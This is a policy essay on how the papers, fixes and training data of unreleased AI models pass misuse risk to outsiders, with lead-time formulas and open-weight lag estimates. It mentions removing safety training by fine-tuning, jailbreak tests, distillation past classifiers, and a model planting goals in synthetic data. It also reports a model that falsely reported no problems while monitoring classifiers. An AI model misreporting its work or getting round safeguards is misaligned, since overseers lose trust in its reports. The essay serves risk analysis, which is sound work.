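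However, this was a small idea in a small contest. METR analysed 77 speedrun records in April 2026 and warned that a trick that helps a 124-million-parameter model may not help one a thousand times larger. The records also leave out every idea that failed. In July METR added that agents may find good solutions to textbook problems without being able to improve the heavily optimised methods that leading companies use.

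Evidence from inside those companies suggests a larger contribution, but most of that evidence is secret. According to Mowshowitz, METR's study of Anthropic attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to AI doing AI research. That is compatible with Epoch AI's result, because a model can speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas. Who had the idea makes little difference to misuse risk. If a model helps a company find an insight a year early and the insight then leaks, outsiders gain up to a year.

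Readers cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The deletions suggest that Anthropic thinks a description in a safety report could be enough to help a competitor, but they do not prove that the missing material is valuable, because the company has commercial reasons to be cautious.

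Useful ideas spread fast once they are public. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes how agents adopted and refined strong entries in the company's contest on efficient training. Sometimes they copied entries that had scored well by breaking the rules.

### Alignment research that attackers can use

Alignment research tries to make models behave as people intend, and much of it also makes them more capable. RLHF, for example, made language models both better behaved and far more useful. More recently, OpenAI found that its models tended to lose track of their instructions during long tasks. The company trained them to remember better, and they then stayed within their instructions for longer. A model that remembers its instructions better is also more useful, including to criminals.

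Other alignment research is risky because it explains how to make a model harmful. Chan and colleagues describe the safety training of current models as fragile and easy to remove by fine-tuning. Developers who don't know this may release a model whose safeguards fail once somebody fine-tunes it. But a criminal could use the same finding to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Similarly, researchers who want to test a method for detecting hidden bad behaviour first need a model that behaves this way. The instructions for training that model would also work for someone who wanted to use it to cause harm.

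The case for publishing a weakness in a model's safeguards depends on whether anyone can fix it, as it does for software flaws and locks. When a company serves a model over the internet, it can change the safeguards for everyone at once, so coordinated disclosure works well. With an open-weight model, people can keep using their old copies, which the developer cannot update. Publishing the full method then helps attackers for as long as the model is worth using, while defenders benefit mostly from knowing that the safeguards can be broken.

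Researchers could therefore announce a weakness of this kind and share the details only with people working on a remedy. Chan and colleagues mention two possible remedies: building models that are as hard to fine-tune for a harmful task as an untrained model would be, and removing dangerous knowledge, such as how to synthesise certain chemicals. Either would be hard to develop without detailed knowledge of the attacks.

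Other leading developers are the obvious recipients for methods that make models both safer and more capable, because their models could do the most damage if they misbehaved, and a safety method that only one company uses protects only that company's customers. But sharing selectively gives rivals the gain in capability along with the gain in safety, and it leaves out academics and smaller developers of open-weight models, who have the fewest other ways to prevent misuse. A company can also call a method too dangerous to share when its real concern is competition.

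METR's arrangement with Anthropic partly addresses that last problem. METR saw the evidence, published its main conclusions and kept the right to say when Anthropic had removed something important. OpenAI went further and published its loss data. Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic published its own curve 12 days later. A loss curve is one of the safer things to publish because it shows how fast a company is improving without revealing its methods, although it may encourage rivals to look harder for the cause of a sudden improvement.

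### The need for computing power and skill

One objection is that a training method is useless to someone who can't train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept much of this, writing that a stolen method is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the standard example of clever methods making up for scarce hardware, but it still used a great deal of hardware. It matched leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power. It reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of one model. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A criminal group with DeepSeek's methods and no data centre could not have matched those models.

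Some insights are also less useful to people with little computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient for a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient for a run of 10^25. With an H of eight months, the same insight would save a large company 16 months and a small group about one month.

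Data are another obstacle to copying improvements. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training settings made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were small, so they may have missed designs that help only in large runs. A new way of filtering data can leak in a conversation, but the recipient still has to collect and filter the data.

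Epoch AI's models could not fully reproduce a method even with knowledge of how it worked. A novice who relied on such a model to apply a leaked paper would probably do no better. Lack of skill is likely to become less of an obstacle as public models improve at engineering.

The objection is strongest for pretraining, where computing costs are highest, and weakest for post-training and other ways of improving a finished model's performance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out these cheaper methods because a small team, or even one person, could use them to strengthen a model that anyone can download. A group that obtains an insight too expensive for it to use can also sell it to someone with the means to use it.

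Criminals may benefit from an improved training method even if they lack the computing power or skill to apply it. If a well-funded developer of open-weight models learns the method from a paper or a former employee, it can use the method in its next release for ordinary commercial reasons. Anyone can then download the improved model.

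## New models built with the help of an unreleased one

A new AI model is the only kind of research output with general capabilities. It can help its users with thousands of tasks, including some its developers never considered, while a published attack breaks one cipher and a software fix reveals one flaw. Its users also don't need the computing power or skill to apply a training method, because the company has already applied it.

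An older model can help build its successor by writing the training code, producing or grading the training data, finding better methods, and preparing the tests and safeguards. Something different reaches the successor's users in each case.

### What the older model contributes

Code is the best-documented contribution. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Tom's Hardware reported that a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and noted that nobody outside the company had audited such figures.

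The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, because AI models produce long programs easily. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to make the training four times as fast. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. Anthropic later found that the scores depended partly on which processor each run used. When it repeated the test on fixed hardware, Mythos Preview made the training 61 times as fast, and the next model, Mythos 5, made it 70 times as fast.

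Faster training code lets a company finish a successor model sooner or run more experiments on the same computers, but it does not pass on the older model's knowledge. A program that loads text faster, for example, works equally well on poetry and chemistry, and the successor learns only what the text contains.

A model can pass on knowledge directly through the training data it generates. In distillation, a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers and can pick up many of the skills in them. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 partly on "synthetic data generated by other models", though the system card does not name them.

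A developer can try to keep a skill out of a successor model by leaving it out of the training data. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic used data from other models to train Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, but deliberately left out cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic still screens Opus 5's conversations for cybersecurity risks, so it apparently does not think the omission is enough.

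An unreleased model passes on much less to a student model by grading its attempts than by writing answers for it to learn from. An answer can show every step of a solution, while a grade on a ten-point scale carries just over three bits of information about an attempt. The grader can't teach a trick the student never finds on its own. It mainly passes on its standards, such as which requests to refuse. But the student may become better than the grader, because judging a solution is often easier than finding one.

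In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which is based on a two-day workshop with 20 experts, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn that a misaligned model could plant dangerous knowledge or goals in synthetic training data. A criminal could later use knowledge that the developer did not know the successor model had.

When an unreleased model discovers a training method, users of its successor benefit from the method without learning what it is. So far, such discoveries seem to contribute less to new models than the coding that unreleased models do. Anthropic wrote in June that AI was speeding up its work mostly in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

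Models also help build safeguards. Before the release of Mythos 5, an engineer on Anthropic's safeguards team had the model translate a set of safety test questions, which customers never see, into six languages. Work like this makes a successor harder to misuse.

The model's mistakes can also affect the safeguards. Another employee asked the model to monitor an update that affected Anthropic's classifiers, AI systems that sort requests. The model reported no problems while 77,000 errors accumulated under a name it had not searched for. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, Anthropic found 41 in which the model had stated an unchecked guess as fact. If a classifier fails unnoticed, the successor becomes easier to misuse.

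### How the Mythos and Fable models are related

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and the public model Fable 5 together on 9 June 2026. They are the same model with the same weights, so Mythos 5 did not help build Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that classifiers check requests to Fable 5, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The partners in Project Glasswing get Mythos 5, which has no cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November for *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

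Someone who gets past Fable 5's classifiers has therefore reached the restricted model itself, which is plainly the access route.

Mythos Preview, a separate and earlier model, may have helped build Fable 5. Anthropic's staff had been using it widely since 24 February, 105 days before Fable 5's launch. Fable 5 is a new and slightly more capable model of the same class, although Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described it as a public version of a model that, less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered too disruptive to release.

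### Output or access?

If a criminal gets past Fable 5's safeguards and uses the model to plan an attack, this could count as misuse of Fable 5 through access, or as misuse of Mythos Preview through its outputs.

It could be called access because the criminal is sending requests to a model that Anthropic runs. Anyone trying to prevent the attack would start with the company's access controls, regardless of how Anthropic built the model.

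But if Mythos Preview's work brought Fable 5 forward by six months, criminals got Fable 5's help six months sooner. A company deciding how to use a powerful model internally should count that earlier help as part of the risk. Google DeepMind similarly says in its safety policy, which Clymer and colleagues quote, that misusing models that speed up AI research could lead to "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

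Attributing every misuse of a new model to the older model that helped build it would go too far. OpenAI was already using a model to help train a released one in 2023, so each new misuse would also be attributed to a long series of earlier models.

A better test is whether the successor would have had the ability by the same date without the unreleased model's help. If so, the misuse comes from ordinary access to the successor. If not, the unreleased model's research outputs contributed, and the lead time is how much earlier the ability arrived because of them. An attack that used the ability during that time needed both the unreleased model's help and access to the successor, so a total for all misuse should count it only once.

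Fable 5 is a good case to try this on, because Anthropic has published a rough estimate of how much AI was helping. Suppose that AI help made Anthropic's progress s times as fast during the 105 days before the launch. Without it, the same progress would have taken 105 × s days, so:

lead time = 105 × (s − 1) days

Anthropic wrote that AI help was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. If the speedup s was 1.5, the lead time was about 53 days, and if s was 1.2, it was 21 days. These figures probably overstate Mythos Preview's contribution, because some of the help came from Claude models that customers could already use. Fable 5's general abilities would therefore probably have reached the public by the end of the summer even without Mythos Preview.

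That conclusion is open to doubt. Anthropic hasn't published all the measurements behind its estimate, and those measurements may not capture the value of training data from other models. A few staff may also have used Mythos Preview before 24 February. The effect is probably larger for later successors, given the AI-driven acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in October.

The test has a different result for cyberattacks. Fable 5's underlying model is very good at exploiting software, but Anthropic found that the classifiers stopped it from making any progress in evaluations of offensive hacking. A criminal who can't get past the classifiers receives answers from Opus 4.8, which was already on sale, so the lead time is zero whatever the value of s. It therefore makes sense to apply the test to one ability at a time, and only to abilities that customers can use.

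Opus 5 is an easier case because Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had launched six weeks earlier. Opus 5 therefore gave most criminals little that was new, even if unreleased models did much of the work on it. Some criminals may be exceptions, because Opus 5 hands cybersecurity requests to the older model less often than Fable 5 does.

The hardest part of the test is estimating what would have happened without the help. Clymer and colleagues offer a useful comparison. They define most of a company's research and engineering as automated when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. A company could measure a new model's effect more directly by taking it away from some teams for a month and comparing their progress with that of the others.

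### When rivals copy the successor

Once a company releases a successor, rivals can train their own models on its answers. A rival's copy is usually weaker than the original, but if it is open-weight, nobody controls how people use it. Fable 5's classifiers are separate systems on Anthropic's servers, so a model trained on Fable 5's answers does not have them. Fine-tuning can also easily remove the copy's own safety training.

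At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had found "large-scale attempts" to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries. It warned that a copy of Fable 5 could make abilities close to those of the best models available without suitable safeguards. The announcement does not name the companies or give the number of attempts. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to copying.

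The worry about safeguards is still reasonable. In January 2026, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that training a weaker model on a stronger model's harmless outputs closed about 40% of the gap between them in a hazardous ability.

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and Fable 5 has classifiers meant to detect distillation. When they detect it, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the rival can still train on the outputs of a good model, but not the best one. Other classifiers are meant to detect people using Fable 5 to build frontier models directly, for example by designing AI chips or the software that trains a model across many computers. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected.

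The company also began keeping all business customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that are visible only across many requests. Distillation can be hard to recognise from one conversation, because a question meant to produce training data may look like an ordinary customer's.

If an unreleased model speeds up the release of its successor, it may also speed up the release of copies of that successor. Suppose Mythos Preview brought Fable 5's release forward by 50 days, and a rival's model depends on Fable 5's answers. The rival's model could then also arrive up to 50 days early. The gain would be smaller if the rival was waiting for something else, such as more chips. Criminals could also eventually get the dangerous skills that Fable 5's classifiers block through such copies, although a copy might not acquire those skills.

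### Safeguards that come with the successor

A company has more control over a successor model than over any other research output, and the successor may have better safeguards than the models it replaces.

Fable 5 was harder to misuse than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break its safeguards for rewards, and none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model behave as though it had no safeguards. Another outside tester asked for help with cyberattacks, sometimes using 30 known jailbreaking techniques, and Fable 5 never complied with a request made in a single message. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so honest users faced little disruption.

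A criminal may get less help with a cyberattack from a new, well-protected model than from an older one with weaker safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's strategy more broadly, arguing that competitors can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, which may make their models safer too. Clymer and colleagues add that wider access to AI can strengthen defences against misuse, though they are unsure whether attackers or defenders gain more.

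A company can also withhold a successor or withdraw it after release. Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend access to both, which it later restored.

These controls work only while only the company has the model. Anthropic thought that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing its weights. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritizing this.

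Withholding a successor does not remove the misuse risk from research outputs either, because the company can then produce them with a new unreleased model, which is probably better than the last.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei proposed in November 2026 that the law should slow this process. Lifland (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Under the proposal, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent a cycle in which each AI model builds the next without people understanding or controlling the process.

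Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before using a new model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the commitment quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Staff could apparently still use the model to build tests and safeguards during that time. The wait could become longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

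The formula for lead time gives a rough idea of the effect of a wait in the case of Fable 5. Suppose Anthropic had finished training Mythos Preview around 24 February and launched Fable 5 on the same date as before.

| Wait | Days Mythos Preview could help | Lead time if s = 1.2 | Lead time if s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 21 days | 53 days |
| 14 days | 91 | 18 days | 46 days |
| 60 days | 45 | 9 days | 23 days |
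| 90 days | 15 | 3 days | 8 days |

The longer waits would have removed most of the lead, but the 14-day wait would have removed very little of it. In reality, a wait would probably also have delayed Fable 5, and older Claude models would have kept helping in the meantime.

Some analysts expect little from a waiting period before researchers use a new model, mainly because the researchers would carry on with the previous one, which would be only slightly behind. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. A wait has the most effect when the new model is much better than the last one.

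Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both analyses use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not independent. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait, and prefers to limit the computing power companies can use for AI research. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If it took six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, the 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks.

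A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, since Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement, which Lifland admits is generous.

Delaying the training of a model may achieve even less. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In Lifland's model, this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

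A waiting period would do less to prevent misuse than to prevent runaway progress. By itself, it would not stop a company from selling a new model on the first day, or from publishing the mathematics and software fixes the model produced. But it would give the company time to test the model and improve its safeguards before the model helped build a more capable one.

Anthropic's 14-day wait could also provide better evidence about how much unreleased models contribute to their successors. For two weeks after each advance, its researchers will have to work on capabilities without their best model. If the company records how much faster the work goes once the wait ends, it will have directly measured the speed-up from the new model, which outsiders can now only guess at.

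## Estimating how much misuse risk passes through outputs

Nobody seems to have measured what share of the misuse risk from unreleased models comes from their outputs. Such a figure would fit naturally in companies' reports on internal use, but the template that Delaney and colleagues drew up for these reports has no entry for it. The template covers how much more an employee could do with an internal model than with a public one, but not how much the internal model's papers could help someone outside the company.

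The closest existing estimates concern attackers who use AI themselves. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by major states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. Murray and colleagues estimated these numbers without AI, then estimated how AI would change them. The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, partly because human experts estimated AI's effect for only one kind of attack, while language models simulating experts estimated it for the other eight.

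Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, suggest asking whether an AI system can do a particular kind of harm, how well it can do it, and whether anyone uses it that way. They assume that the attacker uses the system, but the same questions can also test an output. The published HAWK code fails the first test, because nobody protects anything with the keys it can break. The Firefox fixes pass the first two, since models have turned some of them into working exploits. The third question is hard to answer even for the PHP flaws, which attackers did exploit, because nobody knows how many of those attackers learned anything from the fix.

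### A formula for the output route

The expected harm from a single output is the product of four factors:

expected harm = chance of release × chance of use × lead time × harm per month of lead

The chance of release includes leaks as well as deliberate publication. The chance of use is the probability that someone both willing and able to do harm applies the output. Lead time is in months, and the last factor is the extra harm that person does in each of them. Adding up all the outputs and subtracting the harm they prevent gives the total:

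net harm from outputs = sum of expected harms − harm prevented

The comparison is with harm through the access route, and an attack that needs both routes counts only once.

Multiplying separately for each output matters because the factors are related. Suppose a company has 1,000 papers, of which 999 are harmless and certain to be released, and one is dangerous and has a one in ten chance of passing review. Multiplying the average chance of release by the average harm would overstate the total risk tenfold, because reviewers usually stop the dangerous paper. Averages can also understate the risk, because attackers look for the outputs that would do the most damage.

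### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses an unreleased model to find software flaws and publishes the fixes. Attackers study the fixes and use what they learn to carry out 20 attacks a year. Half of those attacks would have happened anyway, because the attackers would have found the flaws themselves, so publishing the fixes adds ten attacks a year. Employees who misuse the model directly add another 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

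Outputs therefore account for 10 of 10.2 attacks, or 98% of the misuse risk. This high share is not by itself a strong reason to worry about outputs, because it also depends on how many attacks happen in other ways. If the company releases the model and customers carry out ten more attacks a year with it, the outputs' share falls to about 50%, even though the fixes cause as many attacks as before.

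| Situation | Attacks from outputs | Attacks from access | Outputs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stays internal | 10 | 0.2 | 98% |
| Model stays internal, with stricter checks on staff | 10 | 0.02 | 99.8% |
| Company releases the model | 10 | 10.2 | 50% |

The outputs' share of misuse risk can move in the opposite direction from the total risk. Stricter checks on staff slightly reduce the total but raise the outputs' share, while releasing the model nearly doubles the number of attacks and halves the share. A high share mostly indicates that the company has closed off the access route. It can help the company decide where to look for the remaining risk, but it doesn't measure how large that risk is.

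The table also omits the attacks that the fixes prevent. If the fixes prevent 15 attacks a year, the output route reduces attacks by five on net, and withholding the fixes to stop the ten they enable would be a mistake. The share of risk that passes through outputs is then meaningless, because the output route's contribution is negative. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their models because attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That simplification may be reasonable for attackers with their own AI, but for software fixes it could make a net benefit look like a harm.

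The number of attacks from outputs would probably rise after the release, rather than stay at ten as the example assumes, because a public model would help attackers exploit the fixes. Those extra attacks would need both the fix and the model.

### Why lead time has a ceiling

An output gives attackers a lead only until they can produce it themselves. Once they have access to a model as capable as the unreleased one, they can give it the same task. The lead often ends sooner, because a human researcher finds the same thing or a fix reaches the affected machines.

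An open-weight model that matches the unreleased one will end the lead, since anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. A public model that runs on its maker's servers may not, because its safeguards may stop criminals from misusing it. For ordinary criminals, the delay between the best closed models and open-weight models that match them is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the ceiling. A state with its own AI developers might catch up earlier.

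Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay on an index that combines many tests of general ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

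Kimi's weights had come out on 4 November, when the gap was 64 days. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. An open-weight match for Fable 5.1 took 64 days to appear, but Fable 5.2, which scored 368, still had no match in December. Among earlier open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind the closed models, and DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out in December.

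Epoch AI uses a different index of general ability and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

In cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a version of Epoch AI's index that uses cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. GPT-5.4, a March model, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, an April model, scored 162. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points doesn't mean much.

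Two government bodies tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2, an earlier version released in June. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 matched a February model on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, but only a model from the previous November on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that it matched a February model in cybersecurity, but only a December one overall, so by that measure it was less far behind in cybersecurity.

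| Estimate | Ability | Lag | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Fable 5.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General | 4 months | Average since January |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 months | GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 |
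| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 |

The estimated lag can depend as much on the choice of tests as on the choice of models. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, on purpose or by accident. If so, attackers have to wait longer for an equivalent model than the shorter figures suggest. On the other hand, the wait could be shorter for a determined attacker, who would try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which AISI made no special effort to do.

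The delay also appears outside benchmarks. Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview in April. In September, about five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and the model still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. But Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Criminals therefore no longer need Mythos Preview for at least that task.

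### Models that stay unreleased

All these measurements start when a company releases a closed model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The outputs of an unreleased model can come out before any public model matches it, so there is a further delay to add:

ceiling = time until a public model catches up + open-weight lag

OpenAI published ten of Astra's results 33 days before it began to release the model. If open-weight models are no further behind in mathematics than their general lag of three months, the lead time of those results would be at most about four months. For a model four months ahead of every public one, the maximum would be about seven months in general and, on the longest cybersecurity estimate, ten or eleven months in cybersecurity.

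Nobody can fill in the first term for a model that its maker never releases. The lead then lasts until another company builds something as good, which may not take long because the leading companies are close together. In October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same score on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. If only one company withholds its best model, a rival's release soon lowers the ceiling. But if all of them withhold theirs, as some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed, the ceiling rises for as long as they do so. The published lags would not show this, since they compare open-weight models with public ones. Open-weight developers might also fall further behind, because they could no longer train on the best models' answers.

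The maximum misuse risk from a model's outputs falls as the model gets older. A paper that an unreleased model writes in its first week could give attackers months of lead, but a similar paper published just before an equivalent open-weight model appears gives them almost none. Delaying publication therefore reduces the risk even if reviewers learn nothing new, although it also holds up defenders.

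Attackers who get an equally good model don't always catch up at once, because they still have to pick the right problem and pay for the search. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on the HAWK attack, and OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got 372 groups of results. But cost may not stop attackers for long. AISI calculated from the developers' advertised prices that tasks both models solved every time would cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2.

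The same ceiling applies to the access route. Once criminals can download an equivalent model, a customer account for the original and its old papers both give them little extra help. A shorter open-weight lag therefore reduces the extra risk from both routes, though their shares may hardly change. It doesn't make the world safer, because criminals then have a dangerous model of their own.

### The unknowns that matter most

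When factors multiply, the ones with the widest plausible ranges affect the result most. The chance of release is usually between perhaps 0.1 and 1. Lead time ranges from a few days to about a year, so an error in it could change the result by a factor of about a hundred. The chance of use and the harm per month have far wider ranges. Most mathematics papers have practically no chance of helping a criminal, while a working attack on a widely used system might do billions of dollars of damage a month.

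Similarly, Murray and colleagues found that their experts disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which can't exceed one. The experts disagreed about quantities even more when they had to imagine more capable AI. For the one ransomware scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. Small-business ransomware is a common crime with years of data, so estimates for the outputs of models that outsiders have never seen will be less reliable.

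Their method also works poorly for new kinds of attack. If nobody currently attempts an attack, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero, so an analyst has to guess the new number directly. This is a serious limitation for unreleased models, because the outputs that matter most are the ones that make a new attack possible.

The risk from software fixes is the easiest to estimate. Maintainers publish nearly all fixes, attackers have exploited only about 1% of recently published flaws found with AI, and on most machines any lead attackers gain ends when users install the update. Whether the fixes raise or lower risk overall depends on how many attacks they prevent. That number is the greatest uncertainty, and it depends on how many of the flaws attackers would have found without help.

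Harm varies most in cryptography, where a small theoretical advance and a complete break of the same cipher can look much alike in a list of papers. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an internal research version of Claude on the lattice problems behind two new encryption standards. One describes a faster attack for a future quantum computer, and the other three support the standards' security (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The attack would still need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and nobody has a suitable quantum computer. For now its chance of use is zero, and so is the expected harm. A result that made the attack practical would raise both at once.

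Biology has the least evidence, and the harm there may be the greatest. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026) reports that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Attackers are probably much less likely to use a biological output than a software one, because they also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. But a successful attack could kill a great many people, and vaccines take far longer to deliver than a browser update. The ceiling on lead time is also unknown. AISI warns against applying the lag it found in cybersecurity to other abilities, and a model that matches another at hacking may do much worse on questions about viruses.

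Most of the harm from AI training methods is indirect. The lead is the number of months of progress the method saves, and the harm depends on what people do with the models they build. A leaked method can also change the estimates for every other output. If it lets open-weight developers catch up a month sooner, all the unreleased model's papers and fixes lose up to a month of lead time. That lowers the risk from those outputs, but criminals also get a dangerous model a month earlier, which could easily be worse.

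### One severe output among thousands

Because harm varies so widely, a single output can account for nearly all of the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company publishes 5,000 papers and each adds $100 of expected harm, for a total of $500,000. Another paper has only a 1% chance of being used by attackers, but it would give them a three-month lead and allow $1 billion of damage in each month. Its expected harm is $30 million, 60 times that of the other 5,000 combined. If reviewers would stop such a paper nine times out of ten, its expected harm would still be $3 million, six times that of all the others.

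A clean record is weak evidence of low risk. If one in every 1,000 results from an unreleased model were severe, there would still be a 69% chance (0.999^372) that OpenAI's 372 groups of mathematical results included none. Even at a rate of one in 125, the chance would be about 5%. These figures assume that the results are random draws and that somebody would recognise a severe one. Pure mathematics is also a relatively safe field, so the absence of harm there provides little evidence about a model that searches for weaknesses in ciphers.

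Murray and colleagues expect that rare catastrophes also make up a large part of the average damage from cyberattacks. They think experts are bad at allowing for such events when asked for a single average, and suggest modelling them separately. For research outputs, that would mean estimating both the expected harm from ordinary outputs and the chance that any one output causes more than, say, $1 billion of damage. The expected harm could be negative because of the fixes, even if the chance of such damage were still too high to accept.

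AI companies may already have found something in the severe category. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged government agencies and businesses to upgrade their encryption immediately. Parekh (2026), in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that AI companies had privately disclosed "previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption systems" before the warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made such findings, which are separate from Anthropic's four published papers. Government agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders can't estimate the harm without knowing what the weaknesses are. If the warning gets people to replace vulnerable encryption before anyone can attack it, even these findings might prevent more harm than they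 cause.

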